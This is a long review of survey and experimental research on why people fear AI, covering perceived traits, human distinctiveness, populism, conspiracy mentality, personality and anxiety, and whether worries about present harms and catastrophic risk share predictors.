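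Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, proposed that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the human qualities the job needs. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the country's population on age and gender. This is the largest study of perceived traits and fear, but it did not measure agency or the perceived threat to human distinctiveness.

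Respondents first rated from 0 to 100 how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much AI could have each trait "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each job.

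For each person and each job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential was at least as high as the requirement:

match = number of traits, out of 8, where AI potential ≥ job requirement

fear = *a* + *b* × match + differences between countries + differences between people + error

Suppose someone thinks a judge needs a score of 90 for fairness and AI could reach 70. Fairness doesn't count as a match, but imagination does if the same person thinks a judge needs only 40 for it and AI could reach 60.

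Dong and colleagues registered their prediction before collecting the data, and it was correct. Each additional match went with about 1 point less fear on the 100-point scale, but the relationship was tiny, explaining 0.4% of the variance. Someone who thought AI met all eight requirements would be only about 8 points less afraid than someone who thought it met none. Counting matches may understate the relationship a little, because it treats AI that narrowly misses a requirement the same as AI that falls far short.

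The model explained much more of the variance, 40%, when Dong and colleagues used the average fear and average number of matches for each job in each country. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and averaging removes the disagreement between people in the same country. The figure fell to 15% once the analysis allowed for some jobs arousing more fear than others, so part of the result reflects differences between jobs. The match between AI and a job is therefore a reasonable guide to which jobs people in a country will fear AI in, but a very poor guide to which of those people are afraid.

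Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. Turkey, Japan and China were also the only countries where fear was not lower when there were more matches. AI judges were the most or second most feared in every country, and people feared them more than the model predicted. People evidently worry about something other than the eight traits when it comes to AI in court, perhaps that no one can be held responsible.

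Dong and colleagues also compared fear of AI with each country's religiosity, individualism, income and development of AI, among other measures. None correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs, though a comparison of 20 countries can detect only fairly strong relationships. The researchers did not control for individuals' worries about jobs or privacy, their ideology or their mistrust of science, so those traits may explain some of the small relationship found among individuals.

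Dong and colleagues' explanation seems to conflict with distinctiveness threat. They think people fear AI because it lacks human traits, whereas Ferrari and colleagues think people fear robots because they are too similar to humans. Dong's survey provides only weak evidence about which is right. People who saw more humanlike potential in AI did not differ significantly in how afraid they were. When the analysis held requirements and matches constant, they were slightly more afraid, as distinctiveness threat would predict, but that result is hard to interpret because the number of matches depends on AI's perceived potential. Both accounts could also be true, since a patient may want an AI doctor to be sincere and still find it disturbing that a machine could be sincere.

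### Whether the robot findings apply to chatbots

The robots in Ferrari's photographs were threatening because of their bodies, but a chatbot has no body. The closest equivalent would be writing or speech that could pass for a person's. If the comparison with impostors is right, a chatbot that hides that it is AI should seem more threatening than an equally fluent one that discloses it. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same conversation and varying only whether the chatbot says it is AI.

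The findings on autonomy are more likely to carry over, because they depend on what a machine can do rather than how it looks. AI agents that do long tasks without supervision are arguably closer to Złotowski's autonomous robots than the chatbots of 2023 were.

Researchers have begun to ask about the minds of systems that people actually use. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, asked participants to think of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They rated from 0 to 100 how far these systems can make plans and work towards goals, exercise self-control, feel pain and feel pleasure. The first two questions measure agency and the last two experience. A survey could add a question about worry and fit the equation:

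worry = *a* + *b*₁ × agency + *b*₂ × experience + *b*₃ × background + error

If people mainly fear losing control, *b*₁ should be positive and larger than *b*₂. Entering planning and self-control separately would be better, however, because an AI may seem dangerous if it pursues goals but safer if it can restrain itself, and an average of the two could hide both effects.

Gabbiadini and colleagues (2026) measured realistic threat and identity threat separately in a study of generative AI. They showed 138 people a short video, varying whether AI or a human had made it and whether it contained errors, and also measured intentions to use AI. With about 35 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

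People may be attracted to chatbots that seem to have minds, as well as worried by them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) links the mind people see in an AI to how suitable it seems as a companion. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that people who saw companion chatbots as more conscious and humanlike had more positive opinions of them. This contradicted the idea that such people would find the chatbots more disturbing, perhaps because humanlike chatbots threaten human uniqueness. The result concerns companion chatbots, not AI in general.

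People may feel that AI threatens human distinctiveness less as they become familiar with it. Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, ask whether people who routinely use AI tools still feel threatened by new advances. Most of the main experiments took place before such use was common. Repeating them with frequent users and people who avoid AI would show whether the threat fades with use, especially if researchers followed the same people as their use increased.

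## Populist, anti-elite and conspiratorial attitudes

People may also fear AI because of who controls it. Populists, who see politics as a conflict between a good people and a corrupt elite, have reason to distrust a technology that a few rich companies build. So do people with a conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to explain events by the secret plans of powerful groups. People with this mentality seem to view AI somewhat more negatively, but few studies have tested the link, and many of their questions don't separate belief in secret plots from ordinary distrust.

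### How researchers measure the two attitudes

Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove published the most widely used populism scale in 2014. Its six statements include claims that the people, instead of politicians, should make the most important policy decisions, that elected officials talk too much and do too little, and that political compromise means selling out. Researchers usually average the answers, which can mislead because populism requires several beliefs at once. A cynic who despises politicians but thinks no better of ordinary people can score fairly high without being a populist. The statements are also mild, so the scale doesn't separate strong populists from moderate ones very well.

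Populism can divide people on subjects where left and right do not differ much. Opinions of the news media in Western Europe depended more on populist views than on left-right ideology, according to Pew Research Center's *In Western Europe, Public Attitudes Toward News Media More Divided*.

Psychologists treat conspiracy mentality as a general trait because people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, even contradictory ones. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, cite research in which people who thought Princess Diana had faked her death were also more likely to think that someone had murdered her. Their own questionnaire names no particular plot. Respondents rate how likely five statements are to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). These are the averages for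 the 1,640 people who completed the English version:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|
| Politicians usually hide the real motives for their decisions | 8.1 |
| Many very important things happen that the public never hears about | 8.0 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence political decisions | 6.5 |
| Events that seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities | 4.7 |
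| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 3.9 |

The respondents had volunteered for a study of conspiracy theories, so the averages can't be generalised to the whole public, but they show that people accept some statements much more readily than others. Ordinary distrust of politicians can produce a middling score, because someone who gives 10 to each of the two most accepted statements and 0 to the rest scores 4 overall without believing in any secret organisation.

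### Why anti-elite attitudes could work either way

Both the left and the right can see AI as something that a rich few impose on everyone else. The left blames billionaires and corporations that profit while workers lose their jobs, and the right may blame technology companies that conservatives regard as hostile to their values. If people on both sides worry about AI for these reasons, a populism scale could predict worry even where a left-right scale does not. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post on the politics of AI, calls this a "textbook setup for a populist backlash", because people think only the wealthy profit, and they want regulation but don't expect to get it.

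Few outsiders can check what an AI system does or what its owners intend, which gives people with a conspiracy mentality a further reason for suspicion. Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Attitude Towards AI* that such people may expect some evil force to use the technology.

König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, predicts that populists will be less supportive of AI in government. Populists want politics to carry out the will of the people directly, and an AI that calculates the best policy from data does not do that. The paper also considers that populists might instead prefer a machine to an official they distrust, because a machine has no friends to reward or career to protect.

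### Populism and AI in government

Before the release of ChatGPT, König tested the prediction on 1,115 Germans from an online panel. They rated six uses of AI in government, which fell into three groups: administrative tasks, helping to prepare political decisions, and replacing politicians. Three statements measured agreement with a populist view of democracy, the idea that politics should carry out the people's one true will as directly as possible.

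More populist people were less supportive of replacing politicians with AI. The relationship held after controls for trust in political institutions, alienation from politics, satisfaction with democracy, left-right position and optimism about AI. Populism was not significantly related to support for the other two groups of AI uses. All the predictors together explained 16% of the variance in support for replacing politicians.

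This is the best evidence that a populist outlook predicts something about AI beyond distrust of institutions, but it offers little evidence about worry. König left dislike of elites out of the populism measure to keep it separate from political discontent, and that dislike is the part of populism most likely to make people suspicious of AI companies. Controlling for optimism about AI also removes any effect of populism on people's general opinion of the technology, leaving mainly a view about who should govern.

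The evidence only weakly supported the idea that discontented people prefer machines to politicians. Germans who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more open to replacing politicians with AI. So were those with less trust in institutions, but only when the analysis left out the other measures of discontent. Overall, only about 10% of Germans rated replacing politicians with AI at or above the middle of the scale.

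Surveys by IE University in 2021 seemed to find far more enthusiasm, with about 45% of Germans and 65% of Spaniards in favour of giving some parliamentary seats to an AI. But the question also proposed reducing the number of human members of parliament, and König points out that some people may have agreed because they wanted fewer politicians.

### Conspiracy mentality and general opinions of AI

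In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) gave Bruder's questionnaire to 298 Americans recruited through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants also rated 12 statements about AI, half positive and half negative.

People with a stronger conspiracy mentality had more negative attitudes to AI (standardised coefficient −0.22, controlling for age, gender and eight personality traits). Adding conspiracy mentality to the analysis raised the variance explained from about 10% to 14%. This increase is modest, but not much smaller than the 5% or 6% that party explained on the most divisive questions of 2026.

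A tendency to agree with any statement could account for some of the relationship, even though half the statements about AI were positive. People with this tendency would score high on conspiracy mentality but near the midpoint of 3 on the five-point scale of attitudes to AI, below the average of 3.6. Stein and colleagues removed 55 people who had failed attention checks or finished too quickly, which should have reduced this problem.

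The analysis did not control for trust in institutions, so it is unclear whether the relationship between conspiracy mentality and negative views of AI would remain with that control. It might shrink considerably, because conspiracy mentality overlaps with distrust of government and companies, and people with that distrust tend to see more risk in AI. Even if it did shrink, conspiracy mentality might still turn people against AI partly by making them distrust institutions.

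Worry about AI may also make people more hostile to elites. In a survey of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, telling respondents that AI would replace jobs lowered their trust in the political establishment (Labroots, 2026, reporting on research co-authored by Andreas Raff of the University of Vienna). A correlation between populism and worry in a single survey could therefore arise partly because news about AI makes people more populist.

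### A poll of unattributed quotations

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) had voters rate statements about AI by prominent people without knowing who had made them. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, published the results in January 2026. It has a stake in the subject because it opposes preemption, a proposed federal measure to stop states from regulating AI.

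The institute surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, some in a national sample and the rest in six states. Respondents saw, in random order, quotations from Andreessen, the Pope, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Republican senator Josh Hawley, and David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI.

| Speaker | Claim, in paraphrase | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers should use moral judgement and build systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% |
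| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man, installs a rich and powerful elite and undermines American ideals | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science and raising productivity | 38% |
| David Sacks | The United States must help its companies win by cutting red tape and making it easy to build | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

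Andreessen's quotation did worst. Almost as many people disagreed with it (31%) as agreed, while 21% disagreed with Sacks and 18% with Altman. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism but can get excited about AI's uses in science.

Leaving out the names was a good choice, because Democrats might have rejected Hawley's words just for coming from a Republican. The result shows that many voters will accept a harsh, anti-elite description of AI. But the 44% who agreed with Hawley's quotation may not all believe that AI serves a rich elite, because the quotation makes several claims at once. Someone worried only about jobs could agree with it, as could someone who thinks AI undermines the country's ideals.

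Comparing the quotations is even less reliable, because they differ in strength as well as outlook. Hardly anyone favours building AI without moral judgement, so a person can agree with the Pope and still be enthusiastic about the technology. Andreessen's claim is so sweeping that an ordinary optimist might reject it. A milder quotation from Andreessen or a stricter one from the Pope could have changed the ranking.

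Hostility to elites is not the only reason for negative views of AI. In the same survey, 71% of voters called AI either "a big threat" or "concerning", so at least 27% had a negative view without agreeing with Hawley. The institute did not measure populist attitudes or report the quotation results by party, so the poll can't show whether populists liked Hawley's words more than others did, or whether his message appealed equally to left and right.

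Another part of the survey offers weak evidence that some Republicans distrust their own leaders on AI. Respondents read about a candidate whose party and position on AI, one of three, were chosen at random, and said whether this position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the states that Donald Trump won most easily, Republican-leaning voters reacted badly to Republican candidates who favoured preemption, although Trump supported it. However, these voters may have been defending their states' right to make their own laws rather than objecting to a technology elite.

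### Concentrated power and secret plots

A person can agree with Hawley about a rich elite without believing in a conspiracy theory, which adds the claim that a group is secretly plotting to do harm. Toscano and Stone note that Sacks invested in AI while advising the president on it, and that Andreessen's venture capital firm published its own proposals for a federal law on AI. People can reasonably disagree about whether these public facts show that investors have too much influence over AI policy.

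Scales of AI conspiracy beliefs often include statements that people could agree with without believing in a conspiracy. *Dark Future* (Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues, 2025) presents a 30-statement scale developed with 788 Turkish volunteers, whose average age was 25. One of the original statements is that AI will surpass human intelligence and become able to rule humans, which is a forecast about technology and involves no plotters. Another is that only a handful of people will hold the power behind an AI-controlled world order, which could describe either a secret plan or the result of ordinary competition between companies.

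Scores on the scale correlated at 0.51 with general belief in conspiracy theories, but more strongly, at 0.56 to 0.65, with three kinds of anxiety about AI. Other results also suggest that the scale partly measures ordinary worry. The average score was above the midpoint, and people agreed more with the statements about work and weapons than with those about global control. University graduates scored higher than people who had only finished high school, although other research usually links conspiracy beliefs to less education. Using this scale to show that conspiracy theorists fear AI would therefore be partly circular.

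*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), which reports four studies involving 1,897 people, has the same difficulty. In a survey of 300 Americans, belief that powerful people use AI for sinister purposes correlated at 0.78 with belief that AI itself is plotting against humanity. The answers may therefore reflect a general suspicion of AI more than a theory about who is behind it. One of the statements was that governments and companies constantly use AI to monitor people and violate their privacy, which many people would consider an accurate description of online advertising.

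Zhao and colleagues also ran three experiments that come close to testing the anti-elite explanation. Participants read about an AI shopping or banking assistant designed to serve either the company behind it or its users, then rated conspiracy statements about it from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | AI serves the company | AI serves its users |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, United States | 3.61 | 2.97 |
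| Banking assistant, United States | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping assistant, United States and China | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Learning that the AI served the company made people more suspicious every time, though average suspicion stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4. In the last experiment, the effect was much stronger among Chinese participants than among Americans. Describing the assistant as able to act without instructions also raised suspicion by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

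Some of this suspicion was probably sensible. An app built to maximise its developers' profits may well collect data that its users would prefer to keep private, and people can suspect this without being prone to conspiracy theories. The experiments support the idea that people distrust AI more when it seems to serve someone else's interests. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure populism or conspiracy mentality beforehand, so it is unknown whether people hostile to elites react more strongly than others.

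## Anxiety, personality and pessimism

Several studies find that anxious people view AI more negatively, though the link is usually weak. Some people's fear of AI may reflect their anxious temperament more than the technology, but a link with personality cannot show whether a fear is justified.

### Neuroticism, general worry and AI anxiety

Neuroticism is a lasting tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions in many kinds of situations. General worry is a tendency to see many dangers as serious. Pessimism is the expectation that things will turn out badly, which a person can hold calmly. AI anxiety is fear of AI itself, and an otherwise relaxed person can have it.

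Neuroticism is one of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* defines them roughly as follows:

- **Openness:** curiosity and a liking for new experiences
- **Conscientiousness:** self-discipline, caution and a sense of duty
- **Extraversion:** energy and enjoyment of company
- **Agreeableness:** the opposite of being suspicious and putting one's own interests first
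- **Neuroticism:** proneness to worry and difficulty in handling stress

The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale measures fear of AI with 21 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes its four parts. "Learning" covers unease about having to use AI, and "job replacement" covers fear for people's jobs. "Sociotechnical blindness" includes the fear of becoming dependent on AI. "Configuration" covers fear of humanlike machines, which is similar to distinctiveness threat.

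For *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, researchers gave the scale to 3,270 adults in January 2025. The average total was 69.6 on a range from 21 to 147, or about 3.3 per statement, which is below the midpoint of 4. Women, older people, people with little education and retired people were among those with the highest averages. Retired people can't lose their own jobs to AI, so their scores probably reflect other fears, such as having to learn new tools, which the total doesn't separate from fear of job loss.

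A shorter scale, quoted in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, measures fear with three statements: that the respondent fears AI, that it will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. Only the first describes a feeling, so a respondent who calmly expects job losses would score as partly afraid.

### What the Big Five predict

Stein and colleagues, whose American survey linked conspiracy mentality to negative views of AI, also measured the Big Five personality traits. They predicted that neurotic people would view AI less favourably, and agreeable and open people more favourably. The table shows their correlations alongside those from *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study of generative AI that scored positive and negative attitudes separately.

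| Trait | Favourable attitude, United States | Positive attitude, Japan | Negative attitude, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.14 |

Neuroticism was not a significant predictor in the American survey, and in Japan it explained only 2% of the variance in negative attitudes. These results are compatible, because a correlation as small as the Japanese one could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 298 Americans. In both countries, agreeableness and openness were more strongly related to opinions of AI than neuroticism was.

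Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people see the good side of inventions and trust those who develop them. This is plausible, but *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreeable students had more negative attitudes, as did neurotic and conscientious ones. Agreeableness was also associated with negative attitudes among the 350 mostly young Turkish adults in *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* (2022). That study also used AI anxiety to predict attitudes to AI, which is nearly circular.

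Results for extraversion are also inconsistent. *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence* (2022) linked it to negative emotions about AI among 1,530 South Korean adults. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity.

Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) on personality and worry about AI. The closest is by Robert, of the University of Michigan, who combined 26 studies of whether people accept robots. Personality was related to acceptance overall, but the relationship varied greatly with the trait, the task, the region, and the participants' age and gender. An average of such different results would be a poor guide to how any one trait affects fear of AI.

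Some neurotic people may worry about particular problems with AI rather than dislike it in general. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* surveyed Chinese medical students and found that more neurotic students were more concerned about privacy and data security. More agreeable students were less concerned that AI would make care less humane.

### What traits add to age, gender and AI use

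In the American survey, age and gender explained 2% of the variance in attitudes to AI, and the Big Five added 8 percentage points. Nearly all of that came from agreeableness, which had a standardised coefficient of 0.29, compared with a non-significant 0.08 for neuroticism. Three hostile traits (manipulativeness, callous impulsiveness and narcissism) then added less than 1 point. Stein and colleagues did not control for AI use, however. If curious people use AI more and using it makes them like it, openness would affect attitudes partly by increasing use.

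Magnus Liebherr, Raian Ali and colleagues came closer to controlling for it. They surveyed 281 British adults and 281 Arab adults living in Gulf countries, according to *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Participants rated their own competence with AI, answered Big Five personality questions, and said how much control they felt they had over their lives. The outcome was AI's contribution to their well-being, measured by how often they felt emotions such as engagement or a sense of meaning when they thought about AI.

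People higher in neuroticism gave more negative answers in both the British and Arab groups. Agreeable people were more positive in the British group, and extraverted and conscientious people were more positive in the Arab group. People who felt in control of their lives were more positive in both. Age and gender made no difference. Liebherr and Ali had expected personality to matter most, but self-rated competence with AI predicted positive views just as well.

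All the predictors together explained 31% of the variance in the British group and 47% in the Arab group, much more than the Big Five explained in the American survey. But these figures include competence and sense of control, so they don't show how much the Big Five added. The outcome also favours personality, because a neurotic person probably feels less engagement and meaning when thinking about many things. The survey had no comparison questions, such as ones about smartphones, to show whether AI was different. The outcome doesn't measure perceived risk either, since someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to do great harm.

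### How much lies in the people and how much in the scenarios

Personality research treats worry about AI as a trait that varies between people, but worry also depends on what AI is doing. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) studied both in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote 71 short statements about AI in the next ten years, such as "AI is humorous" or "AI determines warfare". Each of 1,100 German adults rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value.

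On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 13 for likelihood, 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, quotes Brauner as unsure whether this pessimism reflects a German tendency or the choice of topics. The topics do matter, since average risk ranged from −22.5 for humorous AI to 68.4 for AI misused by criminals.

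Across the 71 scenarios, average risk and average benefit together explained 96.5% of the variance in average value. Benefit had a somewhat larger coefficient (0.67) than risk (−0.49), and perceived likelihood was unrelated to perceived risk. The 96.5% applies to averages of about 230 people each, not to individuals, and it shows only that people dislike scenarios they see as risky and useless, as one would expect.

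The weight people give to risk may differ between countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* used the same scenarios with 52 Germans and 60 Chinese participants. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Both samples were small and unrepresentative.

Brauner and colleagues did not divide the variance in risk ratings between people and scenarios, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the scenarios' share. The scenario averages cover a range of 91 points. If they follow a bell-shaped distribution, their standard deviation is about a fifth of that, or 19 points. The standard deviation of all the individual ratings was 56 points, so:

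share due to scenarios ≈ 19² / 56² ≈ 0.11

About a tenth of the variance therefore comes from differences between the scenarios. Some of the rest comes from people who see more risk than others in everything AI might do, some from individual reactions to particular scenarios (a nurse may dread AI in hospitals and not care about AI art), and some from noise in single quick ratings. The remaining nine-tenths therefore shouldn't all be attributed to personality.

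Brauner and colleagues also averaged each person's 15 ratings to measure their overall perceived risk. Age and gender explained 4.1% of the differences between people, with older people seeing more risk. Adding readiness to use technology in general, and AI in particular, raised this to 5.9%. Openness had no significant relationship with perceived risk, though more open people thought the scenarios more likely to happen. The survey did not measure neuroticism, which may be an important predictor.

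People who thought the scenarios were more likely perceived slightly more risk (a correlation of 0.21) but also slightly more benefit (0.14). This looks more like a belief that AI will matter than plain pessimism, which should raise perceived risk and lower perceived benefit.

### Do people who worry about AI worry about everything?

People who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about the others. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible harms, from job losses and scams to superintelligence. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variance in the answers. Twelve background traits, including gender, religiosity and political position, explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern.

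A general factor in concern about AI could reflect general worry about life, but it could also come from a settled opinion of AI or a habit of choosing strong answers. Distinguishing these explanations requires questions about dangers unrelated to AI.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans that included such questions. It used latent class analysis to sort people into four groups by their answers about AI. The most alarmed group, 29% of the public, were mostly "extremely concerned" about all six AI harms in the survey. The least concerned group made up 11%.

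The group most alarmed about AI also rated problems on local roads, including speeding, drunk driving and drivers using phones, as more serious than other groups did. But the differences were modest. On a three-point scale where 1 means most serious, the most alarmed group averaged 1.38 for speeding, almost the same as the next most worried group (1.39), while the least concerned averaged 1.59.

Rafe and colleagues interpret the pattern as support for cultural theory, in which a worldview shapes many judgements of risk. General worry or a habit of choosing strong answers would produce the same pattern. But general worry does not easily explain why the people most sceptical of AI as a driver, compared with humans, were a group with only moderate concerns about AI rather than the most alarmed group.

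There is less evidence on larger dangers. In a YouGov poll on threats to human survival, younger adults were more likely than older ones to be concerned about AI, but the age gap was about as wide for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion. There was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. YouGov attributes the gaps partly to a more general belief that the end is near. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of those 65 and over. Some concern about extinction from AI may therefore reflect general pessimism about humanity's prospects. But these comparisons are between age groups, so they don't show whether the same individuals feared both AI and asteroids.

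Some people who worry about other dangers reject concerns about AI. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of people agreed, and 26% disagreed, with a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, often naming climate change. Psychologists have suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger leaves them less worried about others. That would weaken the correlation between fears even among people with the same temperament.

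No published study appears to report how strongly worry about AI correlates with worry about climate change, war and disease in the same people. Researchers could use such data to measure how much worry about AI remains after accounting for a person's average worry about other risks.

### Is fear of AI a symptom of anxiety?

The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* defines the condition as fear and stress from having too little understanding of AI or too little control over it. It cites Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that confusion contributes to this anxiety, because people imagine AI acting alone and forget the humans who build and run it. This definition partly assumes that the fear is mistaken. It also groups two very different causes, since a person who understands AI well may still have no control over it.

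In Travis M.'s survey, self-rated knowledge of AI had almost no relationship with concern (−0.06). If misunderstanding caused most of the fear, people who know more about AI should be less worried. The result is only limited evidence against that explanation, because people judge their own knowledge badly and only ten participants called themselves experts.

Temperament is too weak a predictor to account for most of the worry. With the Japanese correlation of 0.14, about 54% of the more neurotic half of the population would hold more negative views of AI than the typical person, compared with about 46% of the calmer half. Temperament also changes too slowly to explain the jump in Americans' general concern about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, though neuroticism may have influenced who reacted most strongly to the news.

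The direction of cause is also uncertain. The German researchers compared scores on the AI anxiety scale with symptoms of anxiety and depression, a normal way to check a new scale. But anxiety about AI could lead to general anxiety, as when a translator who is losing work to AI becomes anxious about other things too.

Even a strong correlation between anxiety and fear of AI would not show that the fear is unfounded. Whether AI is dangerous depends on AI and on what people do with it, and an anxious person may be quicker to notice a real danger. Dismissing the fear as a product of temperament would also discredit optimists. If agreeable people like AI because they are trusting, their approval comes from temperament as much as a neurotic person's fear does, and neither is evidence about the technology.

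*Measuring young individuals' responses to climate change* notes that anxiety about climate change can be appropriate, because the threat is realistic, and can move people to act. It becomes harmful when it brings panic attacks, insomnia or a helplessness that stops people from acting. By the same standard, a clinician can treat someone who lies awake over AI without deciding whether the danger is real. A high score on an AI anxiety scale doesn't show that a person needs treatment, because the scale measures how much they fear AI rather than how that fear affects their life.

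## Whether present harms and catastrophic risk have the same predictors

Most evidence that worries about AI are correlated concerns present harms such as job loss, bias and fraud. People who worry about these harms may not be the same people who worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The two worries seem to overlap, though age and a few other traits have predicted them differently. No published study appears to have used the same predictors for both worries and tested whether the coefficients differ.

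### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

According to the general-worry hypothesis, each person has an overall level of worry about AI, and specific fears mostly reflect it. A trait that raises this level, such as distrust of technology companies, will therefore raise every fear, from deepfakes to extinction. The rival hypothesis is that people with different values have different fears. For example, egalitarians might worry about biased hiring software, while people who think machines have minds might worry about losing control of them.

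A correlation between the two worries close to 1 would support the general-worry hypothesis, and a negative one would count heavily against it. A moderate correlation settles little. The average correlation of 0.48 between worries in Travis M.'s survey, for example, means that one worry typically accounted for only 23% of the variance in another. That leaves plenty of room for a trait to predict one worry and not the other. Researchers therefore need to fit the same equation twice, to answers from the same people:

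worry about present harms = *a*₁ + *b*₁ × trait + *c*₁ × background + error

worry about catastrophe = *a*₂ + *b*₂ × trait + *c*₂ × background + error

If general worry explains concern about both present harms and catastrophic risk, *b*₁ and *b*₂ should be similar for each trait. Researchers would have to test the difference between them directly, because a trait can be significant for one worry and not the other even when the two correlations are nearly equal. In a survey of 400 people, a correlation of 0.11 is significant and one of 0.09 is not.

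Another difficulty is that some worries are nearly universal. YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general and found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% about technology ending the human race. Even if everyone who feared for the human race also worried about misinformation, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers could not exceed:

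(0.41 − 0.84 × 0.41) / √(0.84 × 0.16 × 0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.36

Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to fear the end of humanity (46% vs. 37%). A smaller partisan gap on misinformation would not prove that the two fears have different causes, because so few people are unconcerned about misinformation that no trait can divide the public much on it.

Some surveys can't test the hypotheses because they combine the two worries in one measure. The 2023 AIMS survey, for example, averaged a question about extinction with questions about harm to the respondent and to other Americans.

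### Four groups in Pew's data

The latent class study by Rafe and colleagues, which linked worry about AI to worry about dangerous driving, is the most detailed account of how worries about present harms relate to one another. It used nine questions from an August 2024 Pew survey of Americans. Six covered concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss. The other three covered excitement or concern about AI, trust in AI to make important decisions, and whether regulation would go far enough. None of the nine mentioned extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophe.

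The table shows the four groups and who was more or less likely to belong to each. The odds ratios compare each of the other groups with the Concerned Pragmatists, the largest group.

| Group | Share | Usual answer on the six harms | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | More Black than white people (1.40), fewer people aged 65 and over (0.70) |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | Comparison group |
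| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | More independents than Democrats (2.09), slightly more men (1.19) |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half not too or not at all concerned | More men (1.96), more Hispanic than white people (1.64), fewer people aged 65 and over (0.49) |

The answers suggest that Americans simply range from low to high concern, although Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind. Members of the three larger groups mostly gave the same answer to all six questions, and the groups differ mainly in whether that answer was "somewhat", "very" or "extremely". One general level of worry would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of sticking to one answer.

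The choice of four groups was also partly a judgement. The model's fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and one group in the five-group version had only 1.5% of the sample. Latent class analysis also assumes that answers are unrelated within a group, and 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated that assumption.

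The groups differed less on regulation than on worry. About 65% of Concerned Pragmatists thought regulation would not go far enough, compared with 67% of the Extreme Alarm group. People who were "extremely" concerned were evidently only slightly more likely to want stronger rules than those who were "very" concerned.

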